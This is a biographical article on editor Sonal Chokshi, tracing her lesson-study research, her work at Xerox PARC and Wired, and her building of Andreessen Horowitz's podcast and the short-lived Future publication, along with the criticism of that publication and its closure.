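# Sonal Chokshi: career and public views of the editor who built Andreessen Horowitz's media operation

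## What did Sonal Chokshi do before she joined Andreessen Horowitz?

Sonal Chokshi is an American editor and podcast host who joined Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, in early 2014. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm, which buys stakes in young technology companies. Chokshi built its editorial operation and ran its podcast. She is now Editor in Chief of Crypto, the side of the firm that backs blockchain companies, according to a16z's *Sonal Chokshi*.

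Before joining Andreessen Horowitz, Sonal Chokshi studied how teachers learn, wrote for an industrial research laboratory and edited opinion pieces at Wired. Much of this account comes from her interviews and the short biographies that accompany her talks and podcasts. Journalists and academics wrote independently about the school project she worked on, and a technology news site covered one public argument she had while at the laboratory. Her own word is almost the only source for her time at Wired.

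### Education and the lesson-study project

Chokshi earned a bachelor's degree in English at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), according to her TEDxSanFrancisco biography. Her biographies at Bookmate and the Computer History Museum list her subjects as English and psychology. While at UCLA she worked briefly in a laboratory for autistic children, and she later worked in classrooms. She then began a PhD in developmental and cognitive psychology at Columbia University's Teachers College.

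Chokshi appears not to have finished her PhD. Her biographies mention a PhD that she "undertook", or "graduate work", but no degree. In a podcast interview, Software Engineering Daily's *SED 889 Transcript* (2019), she mentioned the time "when I left grad school" and said she had studied, among other things, how children interact with technology there.

Grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much university research, covered her tuition. She also worked on NSF-funded projects on early numeracy and the training of practising teachers. One project was about a Japanese practice called lesson study. She calls her role on these projects "ethnographer" (someone who studies a group by spending time among its members), usually in quotation marks.

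Lesson study is a way for teachers to research their own teaching. Seleznyov's *Lost in translation*, a 2018 article on how the practice has fared outside Japan, describes the Japanese form. Teachers compare how their pupils learn now with how the school would like them to learn, and choose a theme that the school may pursue for two or three years. A group of six to ten then studies the teaching materials on a topic and writes a single lesson plan together. This takes ten to fifteen hours over several months, because the plan has to predict pupils' answers and mistakes. One member teaches the lesson while the others watch in silence and take notes on the children. The group then discusses the notes with an outside expert, a *koshi*, who has also advised on the plan. The teachers use what they learn in the next lesson and share it with other schools through reports and open days.

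American educators became interested in lesson study in the 1990s. Japanese children did consistently well in the Third International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), a large comparison of schooling across countries, and researchers studied its classroom videotapes to find out why. *The Teaching Gap*, a 1999 book by James Stigler and James Hiebert, suggested that lesson study might be part of the reason. Five years later, teachers in 29 states were trying the method, according to a Teachers College count cited in Viadero's *In 'Lesson Study' Sessions, Teachers Polish Their Craft* (2004).

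The count came from a group led by Clea Fernandez, a Teachers College professor who had an NSF grant to try lesson study at Paterson School 2, a public school in an industrial New Jersey city. Most of the school's pupils came from low-income homes. Makoto Yoshida, who had written one of the main studies of the practice, joined her, as did teachers from a school in Greenwich, Connecticut, that the Japanese government runs for its citizens abroad. *Japanese and American Schools Learn through Jugyokenkyu* (Teachers College, Columbia University, 2001) describes how the exchange began. Japanese teachers came to Paterson and observed the school, from its classrooms to its lunchrooms. The Americans went to an open house in Greenwich, and Yoshida translated for both sides over a radio channel to their headsets.

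Viadero later sat in on a planning meeting at Paterson, where five adults were playing a game with quarter-circles of coloured paper and trying to guess what a class of pupils with learning disabilities would do with it. One question was whether a child who called two quarters "one-half" instead of "two-fourths" would confuse the others, who would not add fractions with different denominators until the following year. The group met weekly for twelve weeks to discuss such questions.

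As part of the project, Chokshi managed her first online community, using an email list and a website of resources. In the TEDxSanFrancisco biography, she recalls that its members included teachers, union representatives, textbook manufacturers and policymakers. In 2001, Fernandez mentioned a project website as a useful place for people trying lesson study to get in touch.

Citations of the group's papers list one author only as "S. Chokshi", who is almost certainly Sonal Chokshi. According to her biographies, she worked at Teachers College with NSF funding, in New Jersey school districts and at "the Japanese school of Connecticut", on a teaching practice that TIMSS had brought to notice. Fernandez said in 2001 that her own project was the only American one she knew of in which an American and a Japanese school worked so closely together.

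She and Fernandez published a practical guide for American schools in 2002. In 2003 they published a paper with Cannon on the collaboration between the two schools. "Challenges to Importing Japanese Lesson Study", which other researchers still quote, followed in 2004 with Chokshi as first author. Its best-known line is that lesson study "is easy to learn, but difficult to master". Chokshi and Fernandez wrote that American educators who did not know the practice well tended to concentrate on its structure or to "mimic its superficial features, while ignoring the underlying rationale".

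A principal can schedule a weekly planning meeting fairly quickly, but it takes far longer to teach the people in it to frame a question about how children learn and to decide what they would need to see in the lesson to answer it. According to Seleznyov, Fernandez's 2002 study and a later one by Murata both found that American teachers had trouble forming a hypothesis, designing a classroom experiment to test it, collecting suitable evidence and drawing general conclusions.

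American schools also gave them less to build on. Fernandez described teachers who come back from a workshop with an idea and shelve it when it fails, because they have no routine for working out why. She added that without a national curriculum, they put effort into deciding what to teach that Japanese teachers can put into how to teach it. At Paterson, the hardest thing was letting other people watch. William Jackson, the school's mathematics facilitator, admitted to Viadero that feelings were bruised early on, but said this eased once the criticism shifted from what the teachers were doing to what the pupils were.

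Chokshi and Fernandez's 2004 warning has held up well. Seleznyov compared 97 studies of lesson study outside Japan, from a search covering 2005 to 2015, with the Japanese model. Only 4% left out joint planning and 8% left out live observation, so the visible parts were widely adopted. But 63% omitted the preliminary study of teaching materials, 55% used no outside expert and 61% included no account of passing knowledge to other groups. These figures depend on what researchers chose to describe, and schools may have done more than was reported.

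Paterson itself departed from the Japanese model, at least as some Japanese scholars understand it. Its teachers taught a lesson, revised it and taught it again to different pupils. Stigler and Hiebert had presented this as a normal step, but the Japanese researcher Fujii calls it unethical because each lesson is meant for one particular class and the second class becomes a test group. Seleznyov agrees with Fujii, citing Chokshi and Fernandez's view that lesson study is about "intellectual process" and not "isolated products".

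It is unclear whether any of this raised pupils' results. Viadero reported in 2004 that research on lesson study was still at an early stage, even in Japan, and the praise from Paterson came from the people running the programme there.

Chokshi connects this work to her editing. Her TEDxSanFrancisco biography describes her as "focusing on the process behind the outcomes" and taking an ethnographic approach, and in 2019 she called her podcast "the ethnography of technology". Hindsight alone doesn't explain the connection, because her interest in process was already in print in 2004, before she had a career in technology.

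### Xerox PARC

Columbia Journalism School offered Chokshi a place while she was still a doctoral student, but she turned it down because she could not afford it. The NSF was paying for her PhD, and nobody was offering to pay for a journalism degree. She gave the same explanation in the 2019 podcast interview and to Morris, the head of a public relations agency, in *Andreessen Horowitz’s Sonal Chokshi on How to Contribute to Future, Her Influences* (2021). She told Morris that the decision was heartbreaking. She applied for writing jobs instead, hoping to learn the trade by doing it, and took a large pay cut to start at Xerox PARC.

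Xerox, the copier company, set up PARC in California as a research centre in 1970. PARC's inventions included the laser printer and the Alto, an early personal computer. Its business had changed by the time Chokshi arrived. Xerox was losing money in 2000, as Vandebroek, one of its executives, recalled in ABC News' *Xerox's Research Arm Now a Business, Execs Say*. In 2002 it made PARC a separate but wholly owned company, according to Scientific American's *Getting Personal*. From then on PARC also sold research to outsiders. Xconomy, a technology news site, named the IT company Fujitsu and the printing company Dai Nippon among the clients in a profile of PARC's head, Bernstein.

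Once PARC had to find customers outside its parent company, it could no longer rely on internal memos and meetings to explain its work. An editor was useful because people who had never met PARC's scientists needed to understand what they did and why it might be worth paying for. Chokshi's job was "content and community", and she says it covered fields as far apart as bioinformatics, flexible electronics and ubiquitous computing, which means building computers into everyday surroundings. She also saw the research plans of government agencies and of large companies that did business with PARC, and she wrote the texts for PARC's museum of innovation.

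It is hard to tell how senior she was. The TEDxSanFrancisco biography says she "directed" content and community, while *Sonal Chokshi* on Future, a site a16z launched in 2021, says only that she was "in content".

Chokshi told Software Engineering Daily that she spent "almost 8 years" at PARC, and she believed she was still there when Marc Andreessen published his essay on software "eating the world" in August 2011. By early 2014 she had joined and left Wired. If her memory is right on both points, she started at PARC between late 2003 and early 2006 and spent at most two and a half years at Wired.

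In May 2011 The New Yorker retold the old story that Apple benefited from the ideas of Xerox's researchers at PARC. Chokshi and two PARC colleagues, Lee and Pirolli, wrote a reply, which Xconomy summarised in *PARC Fires Back at New Yorker, Claiming Old Apple Legend Misses Point* (2011). They argued that a laboratory has to invent many things like the Alto before it finds a profitable one like the laser printer, and that the number of ideas that succeed is "a function of the volume of failed ones". PARC therefore ran its research as a portfolio, with some risky projects and others more likely to succeed.

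That is a reasonable account of how research works. The reply was also good for business, because it promoted PARC as a partner for other companies. Chokshi would spend much of her later career on similar writing, which explains a subject while helping an organisation sell something. According to the Bookmate biography, she "fought with The New Yorker" over how innovation really happens. The report from the time supports this, though the biography's wording is a little colourful.

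The other PARC episode that she often mentions has no such witness. In early 2011 she briefly covered Bitcoin, which was then two years old and little known outside programming circles. According to the Bookmate biography, she posted one of the earliest online videos about it. The Computer History Museum biography confirms the coverage and the date but doesn't mention a video, and both biographies probably rely on her own account. An early interest is easy to believe, given where she worked, but nobody seems to have compiled a list of early Bitcoin videos that would show whether hers was among the first.

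### Wired

After PARC, Chokshi became a senior editor at Wired, the technology magazine. Her main task was the website's opinion section, which had been struggling. She says it became one of the site's consistently top-performing sections under her, but she gives no traffic figures, and the claim appears only in her own biographies.

Chokshi says much of her job at the section was editing researchers, business leaders, academics and politicians who did not write for a living. She describes them as stars in their fields who had plenty to say but little practice in saying it outside "a captive audience". PARC's scientists had been in much the same position when Xerox stopped being their only customer. Engineers who write for other engineers can assume their readers already care about the subject, but someone scrolling through a website needs a reason to care. A large part of an editor's work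 with specialists is finding that reason in their drafts. Chokshi later took the section's guidelines for contributors with her to a16z.

The new subjects she took up at Wired included Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. Her Bookmate and Computer History Museum biographies both list her among the first mainstream editors to feature it. The dates are consistent with this. Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, circulated the first proposal in late 2013 and the network started in the summer of 2015, so any coverage Chokshi ran before leaving in early 2014 was early.

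The same biographies make this claim about e-sports, where it looks weaker because South Korean television had been broadcasting professional video gaming for more than a decade. The Bookmate biography also makes it about doxxing, the publishing of someone's private details online to harm them, and credits her with coining the term "mood graph" for the data that websites collect on how their users feel. She tried out opinion pieces as drawings, including sketches on napkins. She says she is proudest of the unknown writers she found, some of whom went on to write newspaper columns or books that grew out of their op-eds.

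Her largest claim, made in the Bookmate biography, is that her work at Wired had a part in "influencing tech policy such as software patent reform". The Computer History Museum biography mentions tech policy but not patents, and the TEDxSanFrancisco one makes no such claim. None of the three gives the title of an article, or names a bill, court ruling or official that an article affected, so there is nothing to check. Any influence would also be hard to isolate, because many companies and campaigners were pushing for patent reform in those years. The White House announced measures against abusive patent lawsuits in June 2013, and the House of Representatives passed a bill on the subject that December, but the Senate never took it up. People working on reform may well have read the section, and some may have written for it, but so far the only evidence that it changed policy is her own assessment.

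At Wired, Chokshi used to joke that venture capitalists were the new editors. She told Software Engineering Daily that she meant it as a jibe at people who thought they knew what was happening. Then she noticed that the investors were talking about what was coming, which she calls leading indicators, while her own work dealt with lagging indicators, or things that had already happened. She said she wanted "to go back to leading indicators", and in early 2014 she took the job at Andreessen Horowitz.

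## How did she build the firm's editorial operation and podcast?

Andreessen Horowitz was already publishing when Chokshi arrived. Both founders had active blogs, and Horowitz's had led to a book, *The Hard Thing About Hard Things*. She told Morris (2021), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s Sonal Chokshi on the Launch of Future, Writer Topic Fit*, that the firm had also started an editorial operation that ran reported stories. The firm's podcast, by her account, began about three months before she joined. She told Software Engineering Daily she believed that Chris Dixon, a partner and early blogger, had the idea for it, and that Kim Milosevich and Michael Copeland helped start it.

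The three months are hard to reconcile with the other dates. The oldest episode on a16z's list is from 6 March 2014, which would put her arrival in June, but the Bookmate biography says she joined in early 2014. The firm may have made a few episodes that it never listed, or she may be thinking of when she took over production, shortly after she joined. Either way, the show was very young, and she remembers it as "an internal experiment".

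### The first-person model

Chokshi's biggest change was to move the firm's articles to what she calls a first-person model, in which the expert is the author or speaker and an editor helps. In a reported story, by contrast, a journalist interviews the expert, picks the quotes and tells the story in the third person. She told Morris that plenty of reporters already covered technology well, so more reported stories would not make the firm stand out, and that an expert's view loses some precision when a reporter retells it. She started with opinion pieces by the general partners, who make the firm's investments, then went beyond what the firm had asked of her and got pieces from other staff too.

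The model's drawback is that it removes the reporter, whose job includes doubting the expert. The later argument about investor-owned media centered on this drawback.

The first-person model also suited her reason for leaving Wired, which was to get back to leading indicators. She borrowed the term from economics, where building permits tend to change direction before the economy does and unemployment tends to change after it. The people working on something are the most likely to notice a leading indicator, so it made sense to publish their first-person accounts.

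In practice, she might time a piece to the news, but she never ran one because of it. On a 2017 podcast by the start-up investor Y Combinator, she said that her section at Wired would not cover a subject once it had reached The New York Times, and that she thought the same way at a16z. She wanted either to start a conversation or to join it with something substantial to add, and to avoid the "dead zone" in between, where everyone was talking and nobody was listening. When large companies came to the firm for briefings, she sat in to hear early what was on their technology chiefs' minds.

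Nobody can tell leading indicators from false alarms until later. A venture capital firm sees many start-ups before the public does, but it also invests in some of them, so its predictions are bound to partly reflect what it hopes will happen.

### How she edited

In 2019 Chokshi was trying to write a book about her methods but hadn't found the time. She describes them most fully in her interviews with Y Combinator and Software Engineering Daily.

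Chokshi starts by rejecting ideas. She told Y Combinator that good content is "like 80% about killing crap", and readers never see that work. In her view, an editor should take suggestions from everybody but not put them to a vote, because a publication that prints whatever people ask for has no point of view. She likes to sum up the point of view in two words. At PARC they were "entrepreneurial scientists", and at Wired they were "informed optimism", which she took from Chris Anderson, the magazine's former editor.

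Once an idea survives, Chokshi looks for the person best placed to address it, or the next best if that person isn't available. She calls this test "writer-topic fit", after "product-market fit", the start-up world's term for a product that people turn out to want. When a company the firm has invested in comes on the podcast, the partner who sits on its board does not automatically appear with it. Degrees don't matter much to her either. At Wired she received pitches about how to be a chief executive from people who had never been one. She answered that they could interview a hundred chief executives and write about what they found.

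The person who knows most about a product is often the person selling it. Chokshi saw this at Wired, where the most common pitch she got was an opinion piece about a problem that the author's product happened to solve. She had the author explain why the subject mattered without naming the company or saying what it did, then broaden the focus by a level or two, towards the whole industry, until they found an idea that could stand without the product. If they found none, she rejected the piece. This removed the advertisement, but the author still had the same stake in what readers believed.

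Chokshi next looks for the argument. She told Software Engineering Daily that she treats every episode as an opinion piece or a feature story and asks what it is arguing, even when nobody knows at the start. At Wired she had learned to want "three turns of nuance". In her view, a plain opinion is dull and readers have seen the trick of arguing its opposite, so the piece has to turn again. She told Y Combinator about a popular explainer on artificial intelligence, which she thought had worked because it made an argument about why this AI boom differed from earlier ones. Her colleagues had concluded that explainers did well and wanted more of them.

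Chokshi thinks most of the work on a podcast comes before and after the recording, and that the hard part beforehand is deciding which people to put together. She doesn't write questions. When she boasted of this, her boss, the firm's head of marketing Margit Wennmachers, pointed out that Chokshi was always preparing because she read all the time.

She starts the recorder before podcast guests come in and leaves it on until they go, because people stiffen when someone announces that the show is beginning. She says she publishes nothing without their permission. She asks guests to talk as they would over lunch, and gets them to define their terms early, since people in new fields often use the same word for different things. She also interrupts, because listeners tire of a single voice. Authors on book tours have told the same stories on twenty other shows, so she tries to get them away from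 their rehearsed answers.

Chokshi teaches her editors that they have five "levers" when they edit a recording. In 2017 she listed them as energy, content, expertise, examples and personal stories. In 2019 she again said there were five but named four: energy, content, charisma and arc, meaning the shape of the conversation. The list is evidently a rule of thumb, but both versions rest on the same principle, which is that a recording's weakness in one respect has to be offset by strength in another. If a guest is flat but has excellent material, the editor can move the best of it to the front. Listeners will forgive a loose structure if the conversation is lively.

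She judges the result by "insights per minute". Fixed lengths annoy her, and she thinks a piece should run as long as it needs to. But people will listen to Joe Rogan and Elon Musk for three hours because of who they are, and her show had no such stars, so every minute had to be worth hearing. She never explains how to count an insight, and seems to use the phrase as a reminder to cut.

She did follow measures of attention. Chartbeat, a service that tracks where readers abandon a page, had changed how she edited at Wired, she said in *A Podcast About Podcasting* (Quah, Chan and Chokshi, 2019). She wanted the same for audio, and was excited when Spotify showed her a chart of where podcast listeners dropped off. Few other services offered one at the time. By 2019 she had given up other people's podcasts because she kept wanting to edit them.

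### The emoji episode

When Software Engineering Daily asked about her favourite episodes, one of the first she named was *The Meaning of Emoji*, from 2 August 2016. Her guests were Jennifer 8. Lee, a journalist who had campaigned for a dumpling emoji, and Fred Benenson, who had organised a translation of *Moby-Dick* into emoji. Both had done unusual, laborious work on emoji, so they roughly met the standard of writer-topic fit.

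Chokshi liked emoji as a subject because they seem slight and everyone uses them, but few people know what is behind them. A phone sends a code instead of a picture, and each company draws its own picture for the code. A non-profit called the Unicode Consortium decides which codes exist. The episode could therefore explore the tension between open and closed systems. A shared standard lets people with different phones read each other's messages, while a closed system gives a company such as Apple more control over the design. Chokshi calls this tension one of her favourite themes.

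The conversation then turned to why it matters who sits on the committee that decides which emoji the world can send. Lee had noticed that cuisines all over the world have some kind of dumpling (Chokshi counts the samosa), but there was no dumpling emoji. Lee proposed one to the consortium, which added it to the standard in 2017. Skin colour and flags also raise the question of who decides, and flags become a diplomatic problem when other states don't recognise the country. At the end, Chokshi offered the guests a plug, which they used for Emojicon, a conference they were about to hold for the first time.

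She told Software Engineering Daily that this mixture of technology, people and politics was "the heart" of the show. She was describing the episode three years later and didn't mention what she had cut or moved, so her edits are harder to identify than the choice of guests and the argument.

### From one show to a network

Chokshi was slow to go on air. She first appears as a speaker on a16z's episode list in April 2015, more than a year after she joined, in an episode about how hacks happen. She had never thought of herself as an editor who could also host.

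Early episodes relied heavily on the firm's partners and the founders they knew. She missed the outside experts she had edited at Wired, where she had also handled book excerpts, and began inviting authors. At first she had to beg publishers for them, but by October 2017 she was turning most pitches away. The historian Yuval Harari, a guest in February 2017, changed her mind about technology that enhances people's abilities. She had thought it was simply good until he asked what would happen when only some people could afford it.

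She says that in the early days she would "drop five episodes a week" on very different subjects, so that listeners could choose what they liked and the show would attract several audiences at once. The subjects did vary widely. In the summer of 2016 the show went from Pokémon Go to emoji to software pricing to Ethereum within about five weeks. The pace she describes is harder to confirm. From March 2014 to May 2017, a16z's list has only one week with five episodes, in January 2016, and four of those were about software or data. The show reached its 500th episode on 26 November 2019, an average of fewer than two a week.

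Connie Chan, a general partner, took over as host for *How We Podcast* (Chokshi and Chan, 2019) and interviewed Chokshi about how the show worked. They answered listeners' questions about scripts, equipment and editing, and discussed swearing, verbal tics and failed experiments.

By then the podcast was turning into a network. Chokshi conceived and hosted 16 Minutes, a short programme about the news, according to her biography on Podpage, a podcast website. She later defended it to Morris by saying that the firm analysed news and did not report it. She also came up with Journal Club, which became part of Bio Eats World, the firm's biology show, and she trained the other editors to be podcasters. In early 2019 she hired a managing editor to work on promotion because she had decided that good material needed more help finding its audience than she used to think.

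The eventual size of that audience is unclear. The Bookmate biography says she increased listenership "to more than 100X", but gives no starting figure, and no independent count seems to be public. The starting figure matters because the show was a few months old. A hundredfold rise would mean 50,000 listeners if 500 people heard the first episodes, or half a million if 5,000 did.

Podcasting was also growing quickly. Nick Quah, who wrote a newsletter about the industry, told Chokshi and Chan in 2019 that 32% of Americans listened to a podcast every month, up from 26% a year earlier. The industry had no agreed definition of a listen.

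Other signs suggest that the show did well. Software Engineering Daily's host called it one of the most popular technology podcasts and said he had heard every episode. Chokshi says that Spotify included it in its first set of podcasts in 2015, and that publishers told her the show sold books. When a16z advertised for her successor, it said that individual episodes had inspired policymakers to propose legislation, but it named neither the episodes nor the policymakers.

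### The WeChat essay and the Crypto Canon

In the best-known article from these years, *When One App Rules Them All*, Chan (2015) argued that China's WeChat looks like a messaging app but is closer to a portal, or even a phone's operating system. For example, users could reach city services through it that people outside China could not see. Chan's larger point was about what happens when a whole country skips the personal computer and goes straight to the smartphone.

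Chokshi and Chan spent three months on the essay. Chokshi kept asking for examples, and when she wanted one that connected the digital world to the physical one, Chan suggested a toy called Mon-Mon. Parents at work could use WeChat to send the toy voice messages or bedtime stories, which it would play to their child. Colleagues told Chokshi to split the essay, which ran to about 5,000 words, in two. She refused, though she admits she was scared to publish it.

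It spread quickly among people who write about technology and the media. The economist Tyler Cowen shared it within the month in Marginal Revolution's *Is WeChat the future?* (2015), and Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2015) recommended it to people who follow digital journalism. That December, the New York Times columnist David Brooks gave it one of his Sidney Awards, an annual list of long essays he admires. In *The 2015 Sidney Awards*, Brooks (2015) mentioned Cowen's blog in the same paragraph as the essay, so he may have found it there. If he did, the essay's success fits Chokshi's advice to people starting out, which is to find the few readers whom other influential readers follow.

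Her biographies slightly overstate the award. They and a16z's *Our Top 5 Longreads of 2015* (2015) quote Brooks as praising the essay for "brilliantly marrying psychology, intellect, and technology", but Brooks wrote the phrase about both her essay and Paul Ford's "What Is Code?". In 2017 Chokshi said it was the first time the awards had included anything from outside the media, while the Bookmate biography says only that it was "one of the only times".

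The biographies also differ on what she did. The Bookmate one says she co-wrote the essay, while her 2019 speaker biography for ELC, a group for engineering managers, says she assigned and edited it. The essay carries Chan's name alone, and in 2017 Chokshi said they worked together "as writer and editor". That is probably the fairest description, though her editing was substantial, since she spent three months on the piece and drew out its best example. The Bookmate biography adds that the essay helped Chan become a general partner, which is plausible, but only the people who promoted Chan would know.

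Two other projects were collections. By Chokshi's account, "16 Things", a package from January 2015, set the site's record for traffic in a single day and held it until Andreessen's essay "It's Time to Build" five years later. The a16z Crypto Canon, which she conceived and led, is the firm's reading list on cryptocurrencies and blockchains, a field in which it invested. She had complained to Y Combinator that writing about crypto went out of date almost too quickly, and an editor can keep adding to a list. The list also suited her belief that people had more to read and hear than they could handle and wanted someone to choose for them.

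### The podcast since 2022

Chokshi stopped hosting in 2022, when she moved to the firm's crypto team. The a16z Podcast returned that November with a new host, Steph Smith (a16z, 2022). It is now called The a16z Show and leads a network of a dozen programmes. One of its regular voices is Erik Torenberg, who was a guest on Chokshi's "A Podcast about Podcasts" in 2015 and later joined the firm as a general partner.

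In September 2026 the show released an episode every day, though some had been recorded for other podcasts. Most were about AI, including one on the language of AI safety and one on consumer AI products, but on September 20 Horowitz and the rappers Nas and Grandmaster Caz talked about paying the pioneers of hip-hop.

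## What was Future, why did it close, and what did she do next?

In January 2021, while Chokshi was still running the podcast, Wennmachers announced that the firm was building "a new and separate media property" about technology. It launched as Future on 15 June 2021, and its last article came out less than sixteen months later.

The plan alarmed some technology journalists months before Future published anything. Andreessen Horowitz had once courted them. Anna Wiener recalled in The New Yorker that Wennmachers used to hold off-the-record parties at her home, where reporters met founders. By 2021 the firm had become much more guarded, and Andreessen often blocked reporters on Twitter. Its advertisement for an executive editor described the firm as "unapologetically pro-tech", according to Columbia Journalism Review. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tweeted that the industry needed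 "more independent views, not more sycophancy". In February a source familiar with the firm's thinking gave a milder account in Axios' *The new media mogul* (2021), saying that the firm wanted to add to existing coverage and would leave the exposés to others.

### What Future published

Chokshi was editor in chief of all the firm's media, including the new site, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Andreessen Horowitz’s new media entity is an op-ed page* (2021). Maggie Leung, who had worked for the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and CNN, became executive editor. Wennmachers headed content and marketing, and Amelia Salyers was managing editor. The project had seven people at launch, according to TheWrap's *VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz Launches ‘Optimistic’ Tech News Website*.

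Future launched with more than 30 pieces. In a welcome post, the editors called this a "drop" and promised another the next month. Some pieces explained which technology trends were coming and how much of it was hype, and the rest gave founders practical advice on hiring, operations and other parts of building a company. Chokshi told Morris that she wanted contributors to begin with why their subject mattered and to argue something specific, because very few people can pull off a grand theory of everything.

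Chokshi wanted Future to bring back the excitement that readers used to feel when a new issue of Wired arrived, before technology became part of everything. She had no existing publication in mind as a model. The site would be for people who were optimistic about the future but "not necessarily cheerleaders for tech".

In her guidelines for contributors, which Boing Boing (2021) quoted, she called this being "informed optimists", close to the two-word motto she had used at Wired. Even an idea that sounded like science fiction needed some logic or evidence behind it, such as a scientific breakthrough. Essays could describe what might happen, but not what ought to happen.

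The editors did not apply that last rule strictly. According to Vice's *A16z Launched Its ‘Future’ Blog by Arguing Financial Speculation Is Good*, one of the first essays, "Speculation Is Necessary. Governments Can Help", argued that governments should stop wasting resources on trying to stamp out speculative manias. Another launch essay defended economic bubbles.

Some outside contributors wrote about subjects far from finance. Betül Kaçar, a NASA researcher, argued for a more historical view of biology. Jade Raymond, a video game producer, wrote about how fans can outlast the short-term priorities of the companies that own what they love. Leidy Klotz argued for improving designs by taking things away.

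Other contributors wrote about their own line of business. Joshua Browder, whose company sold an app as "The World's First Robot Lawyer", argued that the legal system should rely more on software. A lawyer for Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, wrote 3,000 words on decentralised finance, or financial services that run on blockchains without a bank as intermediary. The founder of a platform for courses that students take as a group explained their appeal. An Andreessen Horowitz real estate partner wrote about remote work and house prices.

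The site looked plain for such a well-funded publication. Its front page was little more than a list of headlines, and few articles had pictures. Chokshi said she chose this design because she wanted a lot of information on the page and disliked gratuitous images.

### The critics and Chokshi's reply

David Morris, who wrote for the crypto news site CoinDesk, argued that companies that can reach the public directly have less reason to answer reporters' hard questions. He cited Tesla, which reached its fans so well that it disbanded its public relations department in 2020, leaving nobody to take journalists' calls. The technology critic Sara Watson was more concerned that the firm could save interviews and big announcements for its own site and present them in what looked like news articles, as she told NPR's Bobby Allyn in Alabama Public Radio's *Stung By Media Coverage, Silicon Valley Starts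 Its Own Publications* (2021).

Chokshi answered the charge that Future was meant to get around the press. She told Morris, the public relations executive who interviewed her that August, that she saw direct media as "more of an 'and' than an 'or'". She said Future and the press would coexist, and that both were competing for attention with Netflix, games and going outside. "We don't report news," she said, and at the launch she had said that others were already doing investigative journalism well.

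This is a fair answer to anyone who feared that Future would replace reporters. It doesn't answer David Morris's point, because a firm with its own outlet needs the press less, whether or not that outlet carries news. Even if readers get direct media in addition to the press, an executive may use it instead of returning a reporter's call.

Critics also complained that the firm was promoting its own holdings. Wiener wrote that many contributors had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz, and that these relationships, though no secret, were not disclosed alongside the articles. Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, asked how readers would know that an article came from an investor in the company.

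Wennmachers gave different accounts of how much money influenced the choice of subjects. She told Allyn that the site was "idea driven, not 'Where do we hope to make our money?' driven", and that many of its contributors had no connection to the firm's portfolio. But she told TechCrunch, "We want to write about stuff we know and that we invest in." She was franker still with the technology site Protocol, saying in a passage quoted in *Andreessen Horowitz’s ‘Future’ is a media machine* that the firm had a business to run and returns to provide, and that her goal was to advance "the pro case for the future". These statements are compatible if she thought good ideas about a field would help the firm's investments in it, but that would give readers more reason to want to know what those investments were.

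Chokshi defended the editing. She said she "absolutely" hated it when people assumed the site would be relentlessly positive about the firm's investments. She also said she would not run "some essay by some rich guy without interrogating it". *Andreessen Horowitz’s new media entity is an op-ed page*, a longer version of Ingram's Columbia Journalism Review article on his own website, also quotes her as saying that nobody had ever dictated who should appear on the podcast, which only her colleagues could confirm.

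The published articles partly support the complaint about promotion. Kaçar's essay on biology had no obvious connection to the firm's holdings, but the pieces on legal software and group courses were close to what their authors sold. Those pieces resemble the product pitches that Chokshi used to rework at Wired. Such editing improves an essay but makes the author's stake harder to notice, so disclosure matters more. A one-line disclosure beside each article would have solved most of the problem.

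The articles can't settle the question of scrutiny, which depends on how the firm treated reporters. The firm gave interviews about the launch but did not respond to Vice. Eric Newcomer, who writes a venture capital newsletter, had asked reporters at several top outlets, and they agreed that the firm had largely stopped cooperating with the press.

Newcomer nevertheless thought the alarm about Future was "overblown", even though his own profile of Wennmachers had helped to set it off. In *Andreessen Horowitz and the 'Future' of Media*, published in Newcomer, he called the site "a bunch of essays" and wrote that somebody who read nothing else would be "pretty oblivious" to most of what was going on in technology. He agreed with Wiener that some of the disclosures could be better. His main worry was that sources would not talk to reporters. Reporters need sources to get their facts right, he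 argued, and a good reporter can learn from a source who contradicts the story's thesis. When only disgruntled employees will talk, even a fair-minded reporter ends up with a bleak picture of the company.

He was right to separate publishing essays from ignoring reporters, since Andreessen Horowitz could have done either without the other.

Some critics found Future dull. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations company and writes a newsletter, wrote in *The Future of Nothing* that most of the content wasn't bad but took no risks and read like an advertisement for something, "even if it's not immediately obvious what that something ...". He thought the firm should have put its founders in conversation on podcasts, where their agendas would do less harm than in a written article. The journalist Matt Yglesias, who sympathised with Future's view of technology, thought it failed even as propaganda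 because its purpose was so obvious that it would put off readers who disagreed and make those who agreed wary of looking like dupes. He advised making a good general publication and working optimism about technology into it.

Dullness is partly a matter of taste. Boing Boing's reviewer enjoyed the essays by Kaçar, Raymond and Klotz, which were among the least related to the firm's business.

### The closure

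Rob Price and Melia Russell reported in Insider in late 2022 that Future was shutting down. Its readership had grown slowly and then fallen over the summer. Similarweb, an outside company that estimates website traffic, put its visits at about 1.3 million in July 2022 and 423,000 in September, a drop of roughly two thirds (Roush, 2022, *Andreessen Horowitz shuts tech pub Future*).

The last article, an interview about machine learning and biology, appeared on 5 October. The home page still led with a July article about what "the Merge" would mean for Ethereum, although the network had completed the Merge, a change in how it checks transactions, in September.

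Most of the editorial staff had left by then, including Leung and Salyers. Jeff Benson had left after six months as crypto editor, and Nicole Neuman after seven months as biology editor. The newsletter had stopped too.

Only one explanation came from someone who seemed to know the firm's reasons. An unnamed person familiar with its content strategy told Insider that over the previous year the firm had decided a separate brand wasn't worth the time and energy, because Andreessen Horowitz was already so prominent. It would keep publishing, but on its main website. Pixel Envy's *Andreessen Horowitz Stops Producing Marketing Gunge at Future.com* quotes this account. The explanation is rather flattering to the firm, but it makes sense, because Chokshi's podcast had built its audience under the firm's own name and Future had to build one under a new name.

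Commentators offered other explanations, none based on inside information. Charles Arthur, a technology writer, pointed out that a site meant to share good news about a venture firm's investments will run short of material, since start-ups often get into trouble. One Man & His Blog's *The end of Future* (2022) quotes him and adds that the public did not want puff pieces while it was coping with the consequences of the technology boom. Herbert Lui argued in *Contentions* that the closure showed reaching an audience directly is harder than it sounds.

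Zitron had the best record because he made his argument in advance. In June 2021 he doubted that Future would last more than a year or two before it became a content mill for articles by the firm's own companies. He thought a site that rarely published wouldn't learn what its readers liked or give them a reason to come back. Future closed within that time, but without becoming a content mill.

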